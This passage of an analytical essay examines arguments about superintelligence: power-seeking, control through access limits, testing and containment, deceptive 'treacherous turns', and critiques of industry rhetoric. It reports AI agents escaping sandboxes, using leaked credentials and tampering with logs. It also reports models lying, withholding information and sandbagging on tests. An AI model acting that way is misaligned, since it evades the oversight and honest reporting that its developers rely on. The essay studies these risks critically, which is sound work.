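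Thorstad also doubts that random preferences tell us much about real agents. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of the four options are crimes, and it would be easy to add more, but that doesn't make a decent person any more likely to commit one. The comparison is fair if training reliably gives AI decent values. Carlsmith and others doubt that it will, so the theorems don't settle the main disagreement.

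In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He proves that, on several versions of this definition, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position that gives it more power. But many positions can't be ranked by power in this way.

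His proof uses a choice between two options, with four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 50% chance, leaving the others with a one-in-six chance each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should choose the first option, because it is then certain to be satisfied, compared with a five-in-six chance under the second. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 50% chance instead of 33%. Nobody can say which option offers more power in general, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

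The prediction that an agent will seek power is much stronger when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Such power would let it bring about almost anything it liked, so nearly any goal would give it a reason to try, unless the attempt required great sacrifices or the agent was already very likely to achieve its goal. In a world of many competing agents, where grabbing power is risky, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may have little predictive value. It is therefore better at predicting what an AI would do once it could take over than at explaining how it would reach that position.

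AI can also gain power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested, so each of them has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, which again depends on their goals.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or its ability to change its surroundings. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of a few thousand years ago, mainly because of better technology rather than better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can let AI become more capable while limiting its power by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and restricted permissions. For example, a company could let an AI system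 read every invoice but require a manager's signature for each payment.

The distinction exposes the gap in the gorilla argument, but some capabilities are themselves ways of getting power, as lock-picking is for a prisoner. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed training environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The agent had gained access its developers had not meant to give it. The developers could still stop the work, which shows that a barrier can fail without people losing all control.

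Persuasion is another way to get power. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since done much better than professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so the prediction could still be right, but that looks less likely than it did in 2025.

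Competition may also push people to hand power to AI, as Hendrycks expects, because requiring human approval, such as a manager's signature on every payment, slows a company down. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that poorly controlled AI is bad for business, but this is true mainly when a company bears the losses from its own mistakes.

LeCun offers a different reassurance, that other AI systems will get in the way. On Lex Fridman's podcast, he argued that people's own AI assistants would block manipulative messages as spam filters do, and that breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the podcast guests' statements into separate premises. It found that on existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect.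 LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about matters that a comparison with gorillas can't settle, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

### Could people instruct a far more capable AI?

An AI that wanted to do as people asked might still be hard to control. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a true superintelligence would have options humans could never have thought of, so humans wouldn't know what to tell it. Because no human can give an example of such an option, Conitzer writes the memoirs of imagined humans who serve ants.

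In one memoir, humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters. They have never studied disease, because ants don't know what it is, so they can do nothing when the ants start dying. In another, humans have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the ants and spear them, usually before they can do any harm. Humans who may take only actions that ants recognise can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop a fungicide. Others may only pass on information, and they can't explain infection to an ant.

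The last memoir is by an engineer whose superiors try to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans. They decide to send some ants away at close to the speed of light so that the ants can watch other colonies develop at high speed. It is doubtful whether this is still what the ants want, since an ant that understood relativity would be a very different animal.

Conitzer concludes that no arrangement is completely satisfactory. The humans waste most of what they could do if they stay within ideas that ants can grasp, but the ants can no longer judge the results if the humans go beyond those ideas. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes a similar warning from OpenAI that even with "perfectly aligned AI, something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

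How much this matters depends on whether people would be like ants. Ants can't ask a question, follow part of an answer or say "stop". A patient who can't judge her surgeon's technique can still say that she wants to play the violin again and refuse an operation that puts her hands at risk. People could direct a very capable AI in a similar way, as long as it could explain what was at stake.

Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will end up only somewhat ahead of people, who could then follow it with enough effort and help. He finds this hard to believe, and suggests that quantum physics may already be close to the limit of what humans can understand. But he also thinks that many researchers working on controlling superintelligence have more modest AI in mind, and that their methods may suit it well. He is warning about AI that surpasses human understanding in general, though AI that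 did so in only a few fields would raise the problem in those fields.

### Should governments limit intelligence or access?

Picturing intelligence as rising suggests the simple remedy of stopping the rise at some point. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

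OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ". A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The measure is precise, but two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in their skill at hacking, or one might have the passwords to a power station while the other had none.

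Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, would start with the passwords. He divides an AI system's impact on the world into three parts:

impact = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*

*I* is intelligence, *K* is useful knowledge and *C* is access (which Luuk calls "control"), meaning the actions the system has the permission and means to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term covers discovering something new and acting on it, the second following known procedures, and the third the damage anyone with enough authority can do without understanding much.

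For example, a system with an intelligence of 0.8 and a score of 0.5 for both knowledge and access has an impact of 0.95. Halving its intelligence reduces the impact only to 0.85, while halving its knowledge reduces it to about 0.73 and halving its access to about 0.48. Access has the largest effect because Luuk included it in all three terms of the formula and intelligence in only one. The formula is therefore a clear statement of his view but not evidence for limiting access.

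In his simulations, agents look for useful discoveries by testing one idea after another. A more intelligent agent picks the best idea more often and otherwise picks at random, but each test takes just as long. Suppose a tenth of all ideas are good, and one agent picks the best idea 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Random picks sometimes succeed too, so the agents choose a good idea 91% and 19% of the time, which makes the first about 4.8 times as fast. Its speed advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but can never exceed ninefold.

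In some cases, the speed of tests mattered more than intelligence. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, but 9.4 when they ran at computer speed. Compulsory approvals also narrowed the gap between agents, reducing the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 to 2.8 in one digital scenario.

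Luuk concludes that approvals hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately. Approvals do shrink the ratio between a slower agent's completion time and a faster one's, but the faster agent doesn't necessarily lose more time. If one agent needs 10 hours and another 86, making each wait 32 hours for approval cuts the ratio from 8.6 to 2.8, although both lose the same amount of time.

The simulations also leave out some of what intelligence can do. In Luuk's model, intelligence affects only the choice of what to test, whereas a good scientist can also design one experiment that settles several questions. Luuk acknowledges that the model doesn't cover discovery by reasoning alone or races between competitors. He also makes an exception for purely digital settings, where an AI could move money or reconfigure a data centre before anyone reacted. He recommends what he calls "physics in the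 loop" for such actions, such as requiring two people to each turn a key. He concedes that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence could find and exploit in time, such barriers would fail and safety would depend on the AI's goals.

Luuk argues against relying on limits to intelligence because nobody will be able to reduce an AI's intelligence in time if it improves very fast, and limits on access will have time to work if it improves slowly. But people can set either kind of limit in advance, as OpenAI wants to do with its thresholds, so Luuk's argument is a reason to act early rather than to prefer limits on access.

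A more practical advantage of limits on access is that people can check them without knowing how intelligent an AI system is. A bank, for example, can check whether a system has permission to transfer money.

### Control without a single scale

If minds don't fall on one scale, there is no single point at which AI overtakes people and people lose control to it. People might lose control of computer networks but keep control of power stations. An AI breakthrough in mathematics would be a warning only to the extent that the same system or methods also became better at something that gives power over people.

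Conitzer describes a dangerous system that is vastly superior to humans in a few respects and inferior in others. It might create and release an organism that kills everyone, by accident or on a malicious person's orders, even if it couldn't come up with a truly new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. Similarly, an AI that can't read a clock could still break into a hospital's records and talk an employee out of reporting the break-in.

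The gorilla argument can be rebuilt on this basis. Some abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and weapons design, help whoever has them overcome opposition. AI may become much better than people at enough of them. If developers also give such a system broad access and lasting goals that conflict with what people want, people may be unable to stop it. This version predicts less than the original, but people can investigate each of its conditions separately and change some of them, for example by withholding access or building services that stop when a task is done.

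An uneven AI would also have weaknesses that people could use. While robots still fail at most household tasks, an AI system will depend on people to repair its power lines and replace its broken chips. This dependence gives people leverage over the AI, though less if it can get help by paying or deceiving some of them. It would not protect people against a disaster if the AI didn't need to survive that disaster itself.

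## Could people see a superintelligence coming, or tell what it is doing?

To choose sensible limits on an AI system's access, people need some idea of what it can do. Observability is the extent to which people can tell what a system can do, what it is doing and why. Calling AI a superior successor encourages three expectations about observability: that AI will visibly pass through a humanlike stage before it surpasses people, that a superior mind must be incomprehensible to lesser ones, and that it could hide its abilities or aims. The first may lead people to act too late, and the other two may lead them to think testing is pointless.

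### Will AI look human first?

Schneider warns that people who wait for AI to become humanlike could miss something "right before our eyes". Savant systems, which combine superhuman strengths with subhuman weaknesses, may become far more capable without ever resembling a person. Suppose a government planned to impose emergency rules once an AI could pass for an ordinary office worker for a year. An AI that could break into any bank but kept inventing colleagues would not trigger the rules.

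There may be no single machine to watch. Drexler's 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argues that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion is to automate AI research, and that this doesn't require humanlike agents. Separate programs that design chips, write training code and check results could speed one another up. The best warning would then be a change in the pace of research, such as developers needing weeks for improvements that used to take them a year.

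Schneider also describes a "network identification problem". Several AI networks may use the same app, each doing something different with its data, and hidden actors may run parts that researchers don't know about, so even specialists may be unable to tell where a system begins and ends. In an interview with Eric Markowitz for Big Think, Schneider adds that linked systems are harder to monitor than a single one because nobody can point to one culprit. For example, one company's shopping assistants and another's pricing program might together cause a shortage of baby formula, even though each company's records look normal.

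Schneider compares people inside such a network to ants that don't understand how their colony works, but grants that people, unlike ants, can develop theories of markets and ecosystems. Economists, for example, measure inflation without seeing every purchase. Schneider also suggests that an early "global brain" may already exist without our noticing. It is hard to say what evidence would count against this, especially since the definition allows a global brain to be under one organisation's full control. The warning about humanlike AI doesn't depend on this suggestion and is more useful.

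Savant systems are easy to notice because their achievements make headlines. The greater danger is that people will misjudge them by giving too much weight to a single weakness or strength.

### What can one failure or one success show?

An image classifier, a program that labels pictures, may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Researchers can cause such mistakes by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe critics who take these errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, a fake settlement that looks real only from the right place.

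Four years later, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns that people can't see in the pictures. An error that looks absurd may be a sensible response to something invisible to us. People make absurd errors too. Two equal lines can look unequal if one has arrowheads and the other has tails, but we don't conclude that humans lack general intelligence.

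One impressive result is also weak evidence of general ability. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but a high score may not go with other abilities in a machine, even if it does in people. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Melanie Mitchell treats it as a fallacy to assume that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a human's.

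Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that nobody should generalise from a single type of task to a system's overall abilities. That is slightly too strict. AI models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a model that does unusually well on one will probably beat other models on many of the rest. But we can't infer from this whether it will beat people at a task nobody has tested.

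A single error also doesn't show how often a system fails, which is what its users need to know. If a system makes no dangerous mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. A common rule of thumb gives this upper limit by dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, a system that handles a million requests a day would make 3,000 dangerous mistakes in that time.

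Even this estimate depends on the trials resembling real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, during limited use inside the company, failed in ways existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

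Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If it has a 0.1% chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one such action is about 1% over ten steps but 63% over 1,000. A test of short tasks could easily miss the problem.

### Must a superior mind be incomprehensible?

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, quotes the engineer Kevin Warwick, who asks how anyone could bargain with a machine that thinks in "dimensions you can't conceive of". Some of a superintelligence's thoughts might be beyond us, but people can know a good deal about a system without following its thoughts, as they do with chess engines.

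A club chess player can't predict a chess engine's every move, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. She can still predict that she will lose, and she can check the result, since anyone who knows the rules can confirm that her king is under attack and has no escape. A programmer can also inspect the mechanism, for example by looking at which positions the engine examined and how it scored them.

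Machine-checked proofs show the difference between predicting and checking more clearly. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a separate program then tests every step against fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on how the AI found the proof or whether the AI is honest. If the checker works properly, it rejects any invalid step, however capable the AI is. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem is no use to them.

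Chess and mathematics are unusually favourable cases because they have exact rules for success. Nobody can run a program to confirm that a new law will make people better off in twenty years. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing the system's goal, which may be what people are least sure about with a superintelligence. Even in chess, the club player who predicts a win for the engine will be wrong if its owner has secretly set it to lose to paying customers.

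The philosopher Vincent Müller notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that machine-learning systems are typically opaque even to experts, who may not know which patterns a system has found in its data. This opacity comes from how developers train the systems and doesn't require superhuman intelligence. Even a program that rejects credit-card applications can be opaque. Researchers can sometimes work out a system's strange methods, as they did with a small network that added numbers by rotating angles, but large models are much harder to analyze.

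Müller also reports the suggestion that people apply a double standard when they demand better explanations from machines than humans can give. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a full account of every decision. But a model may repeat the same unexplained mistake across a whole country, whereas a loan officer's bad habit affects only that officer's applicants.

### Does mathematics rule out checking an AI?

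In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that people could not, in general, make sure that a superintelligence was harmless. The argument relies on Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker, which could tell whether any program would ever do harm.
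2. Take any program P. Write a new program that quietly runs P, throws away its output and, if P ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if P stops, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether P stops.
4. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Since that is impossible, there can be no perfect harm checker.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, proves a general version of this result but disputes how far it applies. The theorem covers any trait that some machines have and others lack, provided the trait depends only on what a machine outputs for each input. No procedure can decide, for every possible machine, whether it has such a trait.

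The theorem treats an AI as a deterministic Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows fixed rules and never runs out of memory. It also ignores how long a computation takes. Real systems have limits, and for them the number of cases is a bigger obstacle than Turing's result. If a system had to answer within a second and always started from the same state, a tester could in principle try every message up to a certain length. But there are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ possible messages of 40 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, and testing them all at a billion billion per second would take more than 10³¹ years.

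Fox thinks many of the traits people care about fall outside the theorem because they depend partly on how a machine works. Two machines might give identical answers, but one might also write a secret in its memory and then erase it. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, so only the other machine is contained. Speed may matter too. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent than one that gave the same answers at once, and a superintelligence would have to beat people at bullet chess, where each player has only a minute or two. Fox conjectures, but does not prove, that intelligence and superintelligence involve time limits.

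A trait that falls outside the theorem may still be impossible to check. Counting a machine's internal states is easy, for example, but no procedure can decide for every machine whether it both has a given number of states and always stops. Fox therefore shows that Alfonseca and colleagues can't use the theorem against every definition of containment, but doesn't show that a perfect checker is possible. The halting argument also seems to work against Fox's own definition, at least if the new program can run P without exposing anything secret, then print a secret if P stops. That program is contained only if P never stops.

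Even where the impossibility result holds, it rules out only a single procedure that judges every possible machine correctly. Some machines are easy to judge, such as a program that only prints "hello". Fox also points out that people don't have to judge arbitrary machines, because they decide what goes into the ones they build. Developers could write programs in a restricted form that is easier to check, and run only those that a checker approves. The checker would reject some safe programs, but it could avoid approving unsafe ones.

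Nobody knows how to build today's most capable models in such a form, and Fox worries that people understand very little about how these models work. For now, developers have to rely mostly on tests of particular systems, which give evidence of safety but can't prove it.

### If an AI could hide its aims, would good behaviour prove anything?

An obvious way to gather such evidence is to keep an AI in a "box", a closed environment that simulates real situations, and release it only after it has behaved well many times. Bostrom objects that the AI might make a "treacherous turn", behaving well only until people could no longer stop it. Whether it would have a reason to want power is a separate question. In Danaher's terms, it could "play nice" by hiding its aims or "play dumb" by hiding its abilities, perhaps by failing difficult tests on purpose. Watching its inner workings might not help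 either. Bostrom thinks there may be a brief moment when an AI first thinks of deceiving people, but that it might then quickly hide that it had the idea.

Danaher compares this reasoning to sceptical theism, a reply to the argument that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. The philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a deer that suffers unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists answer that suffering that looks pointless may not be, because God may have reasons that people can't grasp. Believers in a concealing superintelligence likewise hold that an AI that looks safe may not be, because it may have plans that people can't detect, so in both cases what people observe stops counting as evidence.

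Critics of sceptical theism say it leads to moral paralysis. Danaher imagines someone in the woods who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. If all suffering might serve a hidden good, a sceptical theist seems to have no clear reason to untie the child. Doubts about AI would not spread so widely, but Danaher thinks they could still paralyse people's dealings with AI. By that reasoning, no one in 2015 could rule out that Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson was already superintelligent and waiting for its chance.

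Danaher sees two possible conclusions. The first is that the idea of a treacherous turn leads to absurd beliefs, so people should abandon or revise it and keep trusting careful tests. David Hume pointed out that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, but nobody lives by that doubt. The second is that the danger is even worse than Bostrom suggests and people should stop all AI research. In support of the second, Danaher notes that God supposedly made everything, so all of experience is some evidence of God's character, while people see a boxed AI only in artificial conditions. He doesn't choose between the two conclusions, and asks how likely a scenario has to be before people in the debate should take it seriously.

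Both conclusions treat test results as proving either everything or nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is dangerous, and that a safe AI always passes a certain test. If a dangerous AI would fail half the time, one pass lowers the chance of danger to about 5%, and ten independent passes lower it to about 0.01%. If a dangerous AI could recognise every test and behave well each time, the chance would stay at 10% however often it passed. But the chance wouldn't rise, so the possibility of perfect concealment is not evidence that an AI is dangerous.

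People need to know how likely a dangerous AI would be to pass a test, which depends on its abilities. To hide its aims, it has to recognise that it is being tested, work out what the testers want to see and keep behaving that way. Watson had shown no sign of being able to do any of this. If these abilities develop gradually, people should see clumsy attempts at concealment before skilful ones. This argument is much weaker if the abilities improve suddenly.

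### Studying concealment in existing models

Researchers have already begun to look for such attempts. The Decoder describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers thought that scheming required strong pursuit of a goal, a conflict with the developers' intentions and awareness of the situation. The models they examined, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, weren't yet capable of full schemes, so they counted "covert actions" such as lying, withholding information, deliberately breaking rules and deliberately underperforming in tests. The last of these, known as "sandbagging", is a measurable form of what Danaher calls "playing dumb".

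To reduce covert actions, the researchers trained models to consider a set of written rules, including a ban on such actions and a duty to be open. A drop in covert actions after this kind of training would be hard to interpret, because the model might have become more honest or just better at avoiding detection. Testing the model in situations unlike those in training would help to distinguish the two.

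Monitors might still miss some covert underperformance, in which case Bostrom would be right that watching an AI isn't always enough. But researchers can measure covert actions in existing models, so they can study concealment before a superintelligence exists.

Researchers can also measure how well their methods work by having one team train models with hidden aims and asking another team, which doesn't know the aims, to find them. If the second team succeeds with eight models out of ten, that suggests roughly one dangerous model in five would go undetected. The estimate may be too optimistic, because a planted aim could be easier to find than one that developed by accident in training.

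## Whose interests does the word serve?

Several critics argue that the word "superintelligence" draws attention away from the choices companies make about what goes into an AI system, which tests it must pass and when to sell it. People who picture a higher being that is bound to arrive may ask how to live with it and forget to ask who is building it, who owns it and who profits from it. This objection is about power among people, unlike Vallor's objection to "superhuman", which concerned what a person is worth beside a machine.

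### Who gains if superintelligence seems inevitable?

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, made the fullest version of the case in December 2025 in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. The paper describes a "manufacture of inevitability", in which executives announce that AGI is coming whether people like it or not, as if technology were beyond human control. When they say that nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". Investors then fund the companies because AGI seems near, researchers join them because the future seems to be there, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. These responses make the forecast more likely to come true.

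Other critics had made similar complaints. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites as an example Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI. Opinio Juris' *Conjuring the End* (2025) says that treating AI as a "quasi-deity" and a necessary stage of world history leaves no room for other ideas of progress. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* that accepting the industry's plans as inevitable would disenfranchise much of the public whether or not the technology works well. Pointing to AI's achievements therefore can't refute this version of the critique.

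O'Sullivan's evidence consists mostly of examples. One is that forecasters since the middle of the twentieth century have kept promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. Good's 1962 guess of sixteen years fits the pattern. O'Sullivan thinks such dates serve a purpose, since they are close enough to justify spending now and far enough away to postpone questions about accountability. The record shows that the forecasts were unreliable, but not that anyone chose the dates for that purpose, and Good had no AI company to finance.

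O'Sullivan also argues that governments have concentrated on hypothetical systems. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for instance, put its strongest requirements on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared, and O'Sullivan concedes that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms.

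*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) offers better evidence for the same point. It examines the voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies. As OpenAI and others had lobbied for, the commitments applied only to "models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which left out nearly everything the companies were then selling. When Altman testified to Congress, he proposed licences for future systems and said little in reply to questions about privacy and copyright. Anyone can check this argument by reading the commitments, without knowing what Altman privately believed.

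The same wording, written for hypothetical systems, came to cover ordinary products within three years, because every leading model of 2026 surpasses the most powerful models of mid-2023. O'Shaughnessy was right that the commitments let existing products off lightly, but the systems they covered were less speculative than he suggested.

O'Sullivan's examples of neglected harms are also concrete. Handheld devices in Amazon's warehouses set workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and help to dismiss those who fall behind. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. None of this requires AGI. The examples show that the harms exist, but not that talk of superintelligence causes people to neglect them. Warehouse workers had trouble getting legislators' attention long before ChatGPT. To support the causal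 claim, O'Sullivan would need evidence such as a labour law that failed because legislators were preoccupied with superintelligence.

### Profit or belief?

O'Sullivan concludes from OpenAI's leadership dispute in November 2023 that "it was never about saving humanity; it was about profit." The board, which controlled the company on behalf of a non-profit organisation, dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no formal control over the board but offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned within days, and most of the board left.

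The board and the main investor wanted different things and the investor got its way, so the episode is good evidence about who held power. The employees' threats to leave are poor evidence of what they believed, since employees who expected superintelligence and trusted Altman to handle it would have made them, and so would employees who were worried about their shares.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) attributes similar behaviour to the opposite motive. He discusses an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a hacking test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Newport, OpenAI had removed restrictions and added dangerous features because it was desperate to do well on a test it regarded as a milestone towards superintelligence. He compares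 this to sending a fleet of experimental cars onto a motorway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way.

Newport bases this account of the motive on a newspaper report and on conversations with people he doesn't name. He also allows that OpenAI may have wanted an impressive result before selling shares to the public. O'Sullivan thinks that talk of superintelligence is a cover for making money, while Newport thinks the companies would behave better if they thought more about making products that people want to buy. We would expect the same haste on either account, and both may be true of different people at the same company.

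At least some of the belief is sincere. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". He is unlikely to have left a well-paid job to promote his employer's product. O'Sullivan could plausibly answer that sincere employees still give a company moral cover. People can sincerely believe a claim and also profit from making it. Their profit is a reason to check the claim with someone else, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

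Newport also claims that nobody has any idea how to create superintelligent machines and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. AI's advances in mathematics since he wrote this make his confidence harder to share, though they don't show that superintelligence is close. His complaint about recklessness doesn't depend on this claim. A company that lets its agents break into somebody else's servers is negligent whether or not the superintelligence it was pursuing is possible, and a law that made it pay for the damage wouldn't need to establish its motive.

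### Does the vocabulary hide the operator?

Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, thinks the trouble began with the phrase "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in 1955 when they asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop, and McCarthy chose it largely to set the project apart from cybernetics, the fashionable rival field. Marvin Minsky, one of those colleagues, later called "intelligence" a "suitcase word" because people pack many meanings into it, such as perception, planning and self-awareness. Sinha argues that the name has led people to judge computing against human thought ever since.

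Reports of the Hugging Face incident provide a newer example. The agents had got past the barriers of their test environment, used leaked credentials and tampered with the logs of their actions. Journalists wrote of "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency". A reader could easily picture an escaped prisoner and forget that a company had chosen the task, granted the permissions and set up the barriers. "OpenAI's test broke into another company's servers" describes the same event and makes it clearer who might be legally responsible.

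That is a useful correction, but the vocabulary isn't all for show. Engineers who want to prevent a repeat need to know that the agents found a way through a barrier that was supposed to hold, and "breakout" is a short way to say so. Sinha's objection to "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's invented facts, is also too hasty. A language model predicts likely text in the same way whether the result is true or false, and Sinha infers from this that it has no concept of truth. But a witness uses the same memory whether she identifies the right man or the wrong one, and we don't conclude that she has no concept of truth.

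The history of the name is well documented. Sinha's larger claim is that such terms "misdirect public concern, and derail legal and policy frameworks", which is a claim about effects, and examples of strange wording can't establish it. (The next section turns to experiments that test what wording does.)

### Skynet and the pool of worry

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça (2025) accept that superintelligence is possible and may be near. They ask why it frightens people so much more than other dangers do, and they blame films rather than company executives.

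Agar and Vilaça borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whom others treat as having superhuman powers. Conservationists have noticed something similar with animals. The public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat, though both are endangered. Agar and Vilaça think threats can have charisma too. Skynet, the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, has a lot of it, while climate change has very little because to people in rich countries it looks mostly like bad weather.

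Charisma matters because worry is limited. The psychologist Elke Weber wrote in 2010 that people draw on a "finite pool of worry", so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. Agar and Vilaça distinguish two causes of changes in worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the danger, such as a paper reporting that a deadly fungus has begun to infect mice. An extrinsic cause is anything else, such as a television series about the fungus with a good cast. They suspect that some of the recent increase in worry about superintelligence is extrinsic. When Elon Musk discussed the subject with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in November 2023, Skynet came up at the start. Agar and Vilaça think such stories draw attention away from duller matters, including lost jobs and the electricity that AI uses.

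The distinction between the two causes is a good one, but the paper doesn't measure how much people worry about AI, how much of that worry comes from films, or whether it has displaced anything. It also doesn't estimate how likely an unfriendly superintelligence is, as Agar and Vilaça acknowledge. This is a gap in the argument, because nobody can tell whether people worry too much about a danger without some idea of how much worry it deserves. In their own example, the 2011 film *Contagion* drew attention to the risk of a pandemic, and few people would now say it left audiences too worried about one.

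They also point out that 8.1 billion people can divide the work of worrying among them. Someone developing a cancer treatment can leave the climate to others. If so, even if each person can worry about only so much, a few thousand more people worrying about AI needn't leave too few worrying about the climate.

Agar and Vilaça do not criticise the owners of AI companies, but O'Sullivan could use one of their analogies. They remark that a firm selling holiday insurance benefits when a film makes travellers overestimate the risk of kidnapping. An AI company that sells safety alongside the danger might benefit in a similar way.

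### Whom would a company's superintelligence serve?

Companies have begun to use the name to say whom superintelligence would serve. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them pursue their own goals, and suggested that they might use it through glasses that see what they see and hear what they hear. He contrasted this with companies that would direct superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, leaving people to live on handouts.

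Mustafa Suleyman wrote about "humanist superintelligence" that November in an essay for Microsoft's AI division. He used the term for very advanced AI that always serves people. He wanted it to have limits and lean towards particular fields, rather than be an unlimited entity that acts on its own. Medicine was one of his main examples, and Microsoft still uses the phrase "medical superintelligence" for its work on diagnosis.

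OpenAI's stated mission is broader. O'Sullivan quotes Altman as saying that the company wants AGI to benefit "all of humanity".

| Company | Whom it says the system will serve | Who would decide in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Each user, according to that user's goals | Users choose what to ask for, and Meta chooses how to train the system and what it may do |
| Microsoft | People and humanity in general | Microsoft sets the limits |
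| OpenAI | All of humanity | OpenAI, within whatever limits its board, investors and governments can impose |

The middle column varies a good deal from row to row, and the last column varies much less. Serving people is different from letting them decide. A care home can exist for its residents while its owner chooses the meals. If someone asks her Meta glasses which running shoes to buy, her interests may conflict with those of a shoe company that pays Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising. Calling the system "personal" identifies whose goals it is meant to serve, but gives her no way to check whose goals it did serve.

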